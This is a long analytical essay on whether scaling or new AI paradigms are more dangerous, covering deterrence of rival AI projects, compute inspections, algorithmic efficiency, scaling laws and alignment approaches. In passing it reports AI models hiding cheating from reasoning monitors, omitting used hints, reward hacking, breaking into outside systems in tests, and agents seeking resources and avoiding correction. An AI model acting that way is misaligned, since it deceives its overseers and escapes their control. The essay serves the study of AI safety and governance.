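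Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this vulnerability, arguing that if every major power knows its rivals would disable a bid for AI dominance, none will make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. They also want states to agree to build data centres far from cities.

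The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, based on a judgement about what is happening inside a data centre. Most data centres do ordinary commercial work, and the dangerous ones may look much the same. The state may therefore attack an ordinary commercial site unless it waits until it is sure, and by then it may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and propose inspections to solve it.

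*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but doubts that it could do more than slow AI down for a while. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could carry out its threat only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives a different reason for pessimism. Attacks might start small, with sabotage of training runs or chip factories, but because each side would believe that its survival was at stake, they would end only when all sides had lost the ability to race or the ability to attack.

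### When an expected shift in power leads to war

War destroys things both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger may promise to respect today's terms, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war, and that it requires a large and rapid shift in power.

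A small example shows how it works. Two states have to divide something worth 1 now and something else worth 1 in a later period. A war now would settle both divisions for good and cost each state 0.1. The declining state has a strength of 0.7, meaning that it can expect to win 70% of the stakes by fighting. War is therefore worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

Suppose the declining state's strength will fall to 0.1 by the second period, and that each side can then get a share in line with its strength. The rising state can give up at most the whole of the first stake to keep the peace. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state, so it fights.

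Fighting leaves both states worse off. The declining state gets 1.3 and the rising state gets 0.5. If the rising state could bind itself to hand over 0.4 in the second period, they would get 1.4 and 0.6 instead. The declining state turns the offer down because it knows the rising state will have no reason to keep its word.

Now suppose that the declining state's strength will fall only to 0.4. It can then get as much as 1.4 from peace, and the rising state doesn't need to promise anything, because the declining state will still be strong enough to claim its 0.4. With these numbers, the states can avoid war if the fall is no greater than 0.4.

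Speed matters because it determines how far the balance will have moved before the states bargain again. If the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 took twice as long, the declining state would be at 0.4 in the second period, and the two-period calculation would favour peace. (With more periods to come, a victory now would secure more, so a slower decline could also be enough for war. The exact threshold belongs to the example, not to the world.)

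A higher cost of fighting makes peace more attractive. If war cost 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would be worth only 1.0, and even the state that expected to fall to 0.1 would accept peace. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so the argument for striking a nuclear power's AI project depends on the attack staying limited. Katzke and Futerman think an adversary could expect it to stay limited. The adversary might use malware, conventional weapons or even a tactical nuclear weapon, and count on the victim's fear of full-scale war. Some measures meant to make MAIM safer would lower the expected cost further. An attack on a remote data centre that kills nobody is less likely to start a large war than an attack on a city, so a government might be readier to order it.

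The example does not depend on how the rising state gains its strength. With scaling, the shift could be slow if several countries build data centres over many years and their models improve together. It could also be sudden if one data centre is the first to run enough automated researchers to speed up AI research. A new algorithm could produce an even larger shift within weeks. But a state will not fight to prevent a shift it does not expect, and a laboratory that made its breakthrough in secret would give its rivals no warning. The danger would come when they found out, perhaps with only days to decide how to respond. Scaling usually gives rivals years of notice, so they have longer to negotiate a deal but also more chances to strike.

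Preventive war is thus more likely when a state expects a larger or faster shift in power, whatever method produces it. Anyone who fears scaling for this reason must believe that it will cause larger, faster or more visible shifts than the alternatives. The claim about visibility is the easiest to defend.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They take this assumption from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, add that states are rational and well informed, and argue that the race is a bad idea if both assumptions hold.

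They reason that an advantage can be decisive only if capability grows very quickly, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. But such fast growth leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that can defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which is hard to reconcile with liberal democracy.

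On this view, a racing state would also have to avoid provoking an attack, and there are only three ways it could do so. Its rivals might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might hide the project, but the building sites, electricity use and chip orders are probably too large to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

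Better secrecy might make rivalry between states more dangerous, because a state that cannot keep pace cheaply by stealing its rival's model weights has more reason to use force. Strict security would probably also mean putting the whole project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They propose a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it believes that the other will hold back too. In their illustration both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table as printed has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round under the usual convention, but the text makes the intention clear.)

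Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With these payoffs, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice if a state puts *p* above 1/9, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends almost entirely on the 2, the value of having superintelligence alone. A government that put it at 9 would hold back only if it thought the rival more likely than not to do the same. At 10 or above, no assurance about the rival would persuade it to hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a race tend to believe that superintelligence can be controlled and would protect its owner permanently, so they would choose a much higher number than 2. Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that war, loss of control and the end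 of democracy should lower the number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it races. Stopping becomes the better choice only if something, such as reliable monitoring of Chinese data centres, lowers the 20% to under 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty nobody can verify is ineffective. The dispute over racing therefore depends largely on whether states can monitor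 one another's AI development.

### What inspectors could count

The largest training runs have needed buildings full of chips, with power lines and cooling plants, whereas an algorithm can fit on a memory stick. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each chip and would record who received it. Inspectors would visit data centres and install tamper-evident cameras, while satellites would look for undeclared sites. The time signals take to reach a chip from several known places could also show its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell which country it is in.

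Arms control often fails because inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They also cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that agreements are easiest when a technology's military and civilian versions look different and the technology is not integrated into the economy. AI in general does badly on both counts, but Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would do well. The project would need the very largest data centres, which a state could keep apart from the computers that run its military AI. Superintelligence would also not be part of the economy, because it would not exist yet.

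On this view, diplomats should prefer that AI advance through scaling. A cheap new method, such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, would leave them with nothing to inspect, and deterrence would not help much against the small groups that could use it. Hendrycks and colleagues say Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rational actors control the dangerous capabilities, which is one reason they want to stop chip smuggling.

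But chips would still matter if training were cheap, because a state would need them to run millions of AI workers, hackers or weapons designers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable a state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If so, the countries with the most data centres would keep much of their advantage after a breakthrough, unless the new systems were also extremely cheap to run. Wide access might reduce the motive for preventive war, since no state would be about to gain a monopoly. However, more terrorists and small states would have dangerous tools. Whether wide access would be good for stability therefore depends on which of these dangers one counts.

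### How long compute remains a good guide

In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if better algorithms shrank the necessary training runs or if developers could spread a run over many sites. The necessary runs are already shrinking. Kaplan wrote for Anthropic in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains, and he credits it for keeping the training of most of the company's 2026 models under 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from the data he released. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning appears to explain much of the difference.

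California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10^26 FLOPs of training compute as a threshold for regulation. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on this number alone could miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

A tenfold reduction would not last long. At the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a run of 10^26 operations would shrink to

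10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

in two years, and it would pass the lower threshold after about 15 months.

Other estimates of the yearly gain vary a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year, including gains made after pretraining. It contrasts this with an older estimate of about three times for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The two-year results differ by a factor of 400:

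| Yearly gain | Size of a 10^26 run after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Such gains would make training runs harder to detect in satellite images. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training used 40% of that, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 800 chips and one megawatt would be enough. The original run would need a sizeable industrial plant, but the later one would fit into an ordinary office or university building, where nobody could recognise it from above.

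The calculation assumes that a small project could use every improvement, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A hidden laboratory may therefore save less than companies do at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, which a secret project would have to obtain along with the algorithms.

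Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov notes that the company's strongest models may well have used more computation. He suggests that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. His figures are guesses, but they show that a threshold can miss most models and still cover the strongest.

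Efficiency gains make it cheaper to match last year's models, but not to stay ahead. The leading companies use the same improvements in their own much larger runs, and according to Kaplan, compute is still perhaps their most important resource. A government that fears a rival's decisive lead needs to know roughly who could be in front, and it can therefore still estimate this by counting data centres. But it can't use that count to tell who has reached a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen or automate AI research.

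If the great powers stopped all training above the 2026 level, efficiency gains would still let more actors reach that level in secret every year, a serious weakness in an agreement meant to last. Another user who replied to backslashN applied this point to Plan A, a proposal that relies on monitored computing clusters, arguing that covert projects would be easier than its designers assumed and that a pause therefore could not last as long. But a pause might itself slow efficiency gains, if Whitfill and colleagues are right to assume that investment in compute drives them.

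Inspectors could also look at how companies use their chips rather than the size of single training runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make AI more capable and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Such a cap would keep working as training runs shrank, because it also covers experiments and small runs. But it only covers companies that governments know about, so states would still need to find hidden chips.

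### Capability that spreads by copying

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the strong model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. An inspector who counted chips would see only the second, cheaper training run.

By 2026 distillation had become a subject of dispute between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself, but both American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

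Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying, and both countries have an interest in the answer. If distillation explains most of it, American export controls on chips look more successful and Chinese engineers look less successful.

The copying weakens the claim that scaling concentrates capability among the owners of the largest data centres. It may also make a preventive strike less likely. In the two-period example, a state fights because it expects to fall far behind, and a state that can copy its rival's models at low cost has less reason to expect that. Katzke and Futerman's point about espionage also applies to copying. If the American government blocked it, American companies' lead would be better protected, but Beijing would expect a larger shift in power.

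However, distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. If they began to keep their best systems for internal research, Chinese developers could not distill them, and Chinese planners would have to guess how far behind China was.

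## Whether scaled systems are safer than new designs

Even if states keep their rivalry peaceful, the AI that one of them builds may not behave as its developers intended. People who think this is less likely with scaling than with new designs expect larger versions of today's systems to be predictable, to improve in small steps, and to respond to existing safety methods. How far each expectation holds depends a good deal on what developers scale.

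### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, a language model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it gave the token that really came next a probability of *p*, it incurs a penalty of −ln *p*. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing, and giving the right token a 10% chance costs about 2.3. The average penalty is called the loss, and it falls with compute in a regular way:

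L(C) = a + bC^(−k)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant a is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The size of the avoidable loss is set by b, and k sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Developers mostly use a version that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as L(N,D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and e is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. If developers divide their compute between N and D in the best proportion, this version reduces to the simpler formula with k = αβ/(α + β).

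Suppose the unavoidable loss a is 1.7, the current model's avoidable loss is 0.6, and the exponent k is 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the total loss falls from 2.30 to about 2.12. Another factor of ten brings it to about 2.00. A company can work this out before it spends the money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, cites a study in which such trends held over six orders of magnitude.

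But the formula predicts only the loss, and a dangerous ability can change a great deal while the loss hardly moves. If passages about making pathogens were one part in 100,000 of the test text, and the model's loss on them fell from 3 to 1, the overall loss would fall by 0.00002, too little to notice.

Long tasks cause a different problem, because gradual improvement at each step can take the whole task from nearly hopeless to likely to succeed. If a cyberattack needs fifty successful steps in a row, with no chance to recover from a mistake, an AI agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it would succeed about once in 13 attempts, and at 99% about six times in ten.

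Researchers have argued for years about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and then appear in larger ones. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) attributes the apparent unpredictability to the choice of metric. On this view, anyone who had measured a model's success at each step of an attack would have foreseen its ability to carry out the whole attack. Shah and colleagues accept that metrics explain many of the jumps. But they point out that people often care about the measure that jumps, as a power grid operator cares whether an attack will work, and that researchers may think of the smooth measure only after the jump.

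Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre's study as evidence *for* predictability, because his team had forecast the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. The two results are compatible, since irregularities on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. An average may be good enough for forecasting how useful a model will be, but it is much less helpful to someone worried about one particular ability.

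Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test models. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in Gadre's models but followed a clean trend in another group's. They think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) later concluded that better metrics reduce the problem without removing it. It also reported that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same. However, researchers still have to train one such model to find out what those capabilities are. Reinforcement learning can also change them afterwards, as it seems to have done with the three Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text.

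Very large jumps seem to be rare. Shah and colleagues searched for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and found only a few. One was a task that a contest had picked because it misled language models, and the jump came with roughly ten times more compute. A new design would lack even this imperfect record. Its developers would have to train it at several sizes before they could extrapolate its performance, which might change with scale quite differently from that of today's models. Scaling is therefore more predictable for general ability, but this advantage is much smaller for the specific abilities that could cause a disaster.

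### Small steps and the compute overhang

DeepMind's strategy depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as compute, data and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each generation of models before building the next. Occasional surprises are tolerable if they are small and confined to narrow abilities.

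The assumption relates capability to these inputs, not to time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise rapidly without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect to need AI to speed up safety research as well. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law would still see such progress as a jump.

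A new method could also break continuity in their sense, because of the compute overhang. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that scaling up took most of that time, and that the next method will not have to wait for it. If someone found that method in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Researchers would then lose the chance to discover problems in weaker intermediate models.

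The size of the jump from a breakthrough would depend partly on how much computing power is already available. Training compute has been doubling about every six months, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand. Even if continued scaling is gradual, it may therefore make a later breakthrough more sudden.

The overhang also appears in arguments against slowing down. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of an overhang. His argument works best against a limit on training runs. During such a limit, companies might go on buying chips to serve their customers, and when it ended they could make up for the lost growth all at once. A limit that also covered chips would not have this effect. Suppose that both the stock of AI computing power and the largest training run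 would otherwise grow fourfold a year, and that a policy lasts for three years:

| Policy | Computing stock after three years | Largest run after three years | Immediate leap when the policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64 times today's | 64 times today's | none |
| Limit on training runs only | 64 times today's | same as today's | up to 64-fold |
| Limit on training runs and chips | same as today's | same as today's | none |

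If a new method were discovered after three years, 64 times today's computing power would be available in the first two cases, and only today's amount in the last. So slower growth creates an overhang only if it limits the use of chips more than their production. Even if only training runs were limited, the leap would probably be smaller than the table indicates, because companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips. Ideas could also accumulate during a pause, although researchers could not test those that need very large experiments.

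Astral Codex Ten also gives a reason to doubt that a new method would cause a jump. Earlier paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an older method had stopped improving with more compute. If language models stopped improving, laboratories would try ideas they already had, and progress would resume roughly where it had stopped. This is plausible if companies look for a replacement only when they need one, and if it starts out no better than what they have. A method found earlier, for other reasons, might still cause a jump.

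### Whether today's safety work would still apply

Shah and colleagues plan for AI built within the current paradigm, partly for practical reasons. They think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safety methods that companies could use at any time, and designing these requires some idea of how the AI will work.

The assumption would fail if scaling stopped producing gains or if the field moved to a different approach. As evidence that scaling will continue to work, they cite the long record of gains from more compute, more data and better algorithms, and an analysis of whether the growth can last. The analysis found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible in 2030. The possible obstacles it examined were electricity, chip production, a shortage of data, and the minimum time signals need to pass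 through a very large network.

They argue that a change of paradigm is unlikely because engineers have trained in today's methods and investors have paid for data centres suited to them. They know of no alternative that is close to competitive, and they expect few people to have a reason to bet on an unproven one as long as today's methods keep improving. The one counterargument they mention is that rising costs make a cheaper approach more attractive.

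A new paradigm may not be far off, though. Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. This is thin evidence because it rests on a single interval between two inventions. Still, the estimate shows that AGI could need a new paradigm without being decades away, although the 2022 respondents rated new paradigms and late arrival as equally harmless.

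If scaling stopped improving models, much of DeepMind's research would lose its purpose because the danger it is meant to prevent would disappear. If the field moved to a new paradigm, Shah and colleagues expect that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to rethink their approach from the start. The best safety argument for scaling is probably that it would preserve some of the value of years of work on testing, monitoring and controlling models.

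The value of staying within the current paradigm depends on what counts as the same paradigm. Shah and colleagues include any approach that relies on large amounts of compute and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that use these more efficiently. Their examples of rival paradigms are systems that hardly learn and uploaded human minds. Such a broad definition could include many designs that would behave very differently from today's chatbots. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019 that learns by trial and error. MuZero and language models are both machine learning, but Byrnes considers them wildly different for alignment purposes. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he compares treating them alike to expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. So Shah and colleagues could be right that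 the current paradigm will continue, and their methods could still stop working.

Companies test a language model before they release it and assume that customers will use the same model. Even a modest addition, such as continual learning, could make that assumption false. A model that kept learning might fail a hacking test in March and teach itself to pass by May. The forum post *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* describes a year of surprising improvements in methods for efficient continual learning. A model's goals might also drift as it learns in use, but Shah and colleagues leave this danger to future research because they think current models learn too weakly during use. A language model with strong continual learning would count as a hybrid in the 2022 survey. Respondents thought the hybrid path was the most plausible and rated it fairly mild, but it too could undermine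 today's tests.

### Reasoning that people can read

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. A language agent stores its goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next, so its developer can state a goal in words. Older agents learned from a numerical reward, which often failed to capture what people wanted. For example, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A language model can interpret an instruction to win the race as people mean it. If the agent forms a bad plan, somebody can read it before the agent carries it out.

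In 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues extended the point about readable plans to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, so on a hard enough problem it has to store intermediate results in the text, where a person or another AI can check them for signs of trouble. The researchers called this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it by building models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, or by training models to make their written reasoning look good.

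Experiments from the same year support the warning. When an OpenAI team penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. An Anthropic team added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Readable reasoning is therefore an incomplete record, and monitors can rely on it most when the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem.

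*Foom & Doom 2* gives a more general explanation of why language models have seemed fairly safe and why this may not last. Byrnes thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitation. Pretraining directly turns the observation that a person wrote something into a tendency to write the same thing. He illustrates this with numbers he admits are invented. A model's chance of producing a correct, difficult proof might be 10^(−50) before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining would then supply 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. People who write helpful things online are seldom hiding a murderous plan, so a model that imitates them seldom will be either.

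Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead rewards whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating if the checks are poor. Byrnes expects that developers could turn language models into AGI only by relying much more on this training and much less on imitation, and that this would remove what had made the models safe. His numbers are made up, he has not measured the shift, and he leaves open whether better training could avoid most of the harm. Still, "scaling" can mean using more compute for pretraining or for reinforcement learning, and the two could have opposite effects on safety.

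### A brain-like method with little warning

Byrnes expects the greater danger to come from AI other than language models. He thinks the human cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, which let people invent farming, science and rockets without the brain being redesigned. If he is right, an algorithm this capable already exists, and somebody may discover how it works.

A brain-like system would build up its abilities without imitating text, somewhat like AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes infers that most of the difficulty comes early, so by the time the system can do anything important that language models cannot, its developers will have nearly everything they need for superintelligence. He estimates that at most about two years would separate these two points, and he can imagine a single training run passing both in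 the same week. The developers might never release a weaker version, in which case the public would see no early accidents and safety researchers would have nothing to practise on.

The system's aims would come from a reward function written in code, and Byrnes believes nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the system care about people.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* whom others call Ryan objects that less efficient versions of the new method would appear first and need enormous amounts of compute. He expects somebody to use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models, which would make progress smoother. He thinks takeoff would take six months to a few years, possibly as long as a decade.

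He supports this with figures from Go. Each tenfold increase in compute seems to have raised AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. Going from a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level of 7.5 would then take very roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that is matching top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate the same climb would take

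10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000

times more compute.

How long a 40,000-fold increase in compute would take depends on how much the first human-level system uses. If that system already filled the largest data centre, fourfold annual growth would take more than seven years to supply the increase, unless the algorithms improved. If it ran on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, a company with 40,000 similar chips could supply the compute immediately, provided the method could use them all at once. The two men's disagreement about warning time is therefore largely about how much compute the method will need when it first becomes useful.

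Another commenter argues that evolution builds things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they evolved. A respondent compares this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. The copier may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors had working machines at every stage. These analogies make both slow and sudden progress imaginable, but they don't indicate how likely either is.

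Byrnes has changed his mind a little about language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a conversation from February 2026, he drops his earlier claim that they would plateau and concedes that their abilities would have surprised him. He still thinks they struggle with really novel problems. In 2025, he wrote that he expected them to be no more than an ordinary research tool in the search for a brain-like algorithm.

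If language models help to find the new algorithm, scaling is a step towards the new paradigm. Byrnes accepts this possibility but thinks it changes little, because the dangerous period would begin after the discovery, whoever made it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that if language models did reach AGI, he would expect them to then invent the more dangerous kind. A government that preferred scaling because it was familiar might then still end up with the new kind of system.

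### When the agents are the danger

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, argued with several colleagues in 2025 that the main danger comes from scaling up agents. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running, acquire resources and avoid correction. A more capable agent will be better at all three and at hiding what it is doing. This concern extends well beyond Bengio's group. In *The Singapore Consensus*, which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe more powerful agents as a core focus of AI developers and expect "new major risks and opportunities" as their use grows. In 2026, agents from several leading companies broke into real outside systems during tests.

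Bengio and his colleagues propose a system without goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions with probabilities, which it works out from those theories. The system is meant to use many theories, weighted by plausibility, rather than only the best one.

Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power station, and Scientist AI has to judge the risk. It has three theories of how the station works, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The combined estimate is

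0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. If the rule is to block anything above 1%, the agent has to stop. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have reported 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

Bengio and his colleagues expect extra compute to make these estimates more accurate, which would make larger systems safer. With agents, they fear that larger systems would be more dangerous. But their 2025 paper is a research plan, and the scheme depends on the right theory being among those the system considers. It is also easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carry out the answer, and ask again. A few lines of code could automate the loop. The design therefore protects people only if those who have it choose not to do this, or if someone stops them.

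Eric Drexler had already questioned the need for a single general agent in 2019. He argued that people want particular jobs done and that separate AI services could do them, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Some would develop new services. Together they could accomplish as much as a superintelligence, and AI could speed up its own development, without any one system having long-term plans.

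Drexler's proposal concerns how people organise AI more than the technique inside it, so developers could build the separate services he proposes by scaling today's methods. They have strong commercial reasons to build general agents instead, because a customer with a complicated project would rather hand it to one agent than supervise twenty services. Splitting AI up also creates a security problem, and Shah and colleagues cite Drexler's work on this point. A dangerous capability might arise only when several components work together, and each component might be easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, since an attacker could rebuild it without them. Separate services might therefore lower the risk of a power-seeking AI while making misuse harder to prevent.

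### Two meanings of "new paradigm"

Bengio wants developers to adopt a new design because it would be safer, while Byrnes fears that researchers will find one because it works better. The 2022 survey's definition of a new paradigm covers both. Respondents who pictured something like Scientist AI had good reason to rate its harm low, and those who pictured a brain-like algorithm had good reason to rate its harm very high. The published average of 0.34 does not show which kind of design respondents had in mind.

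Safer designs and more powerful ones are unlikely to spread in the same way. Shah and colleagues list obstacles facing any rival to today's methods, such as existing data centres, trained engineers and cautious investors, and these also stand in the way of a safer design. A method that did far more with far less compute would overcome them without help, since everyone who adopted it would gain, but a method that was merely safer would need a government, an agreement between companies or a very patient funder. A new paradigm that takes over without such support will therefore probably be one that people chose for its power. Anyone who gave a new paradigm a low rating for destabilisation while imagining an ordinary market shift was probably too optimistic.

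The technique alone does not show whether a design is safe or dangerous. Byrnes himself works on how to give a brain-like AI something like human compassion. If he succeeded, the algorithm he fears could also be the basis of a safe system. Outsiders can't rely on researchers' descriptions of their work either. Byrnes complains in *Foom & Doom 1* that nearly everyone he can think of who is looking for a more powerful paradigm already presents the search as a contribution to safety, under headings such as controllability, robustness and interpretability. He thinks most of them are sincere. A government that restricted large language models and exempted "safer alternatives" could therefore protect the research that worries him most.

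## Interviews and analysis on AI that automates AI research

AI companies increasingly use their scaled-up models for AI research. If those models became good enough to replace human researchers, scaling could speed up work on every kind of method, including one that might replace deep learning. It could also start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, faster each time.

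### What 25 researchers feared

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came from personal contacts and from earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. That request should have widened the range of opinion, but none of these methods was likely to reach researchers who had never thought about the subject.

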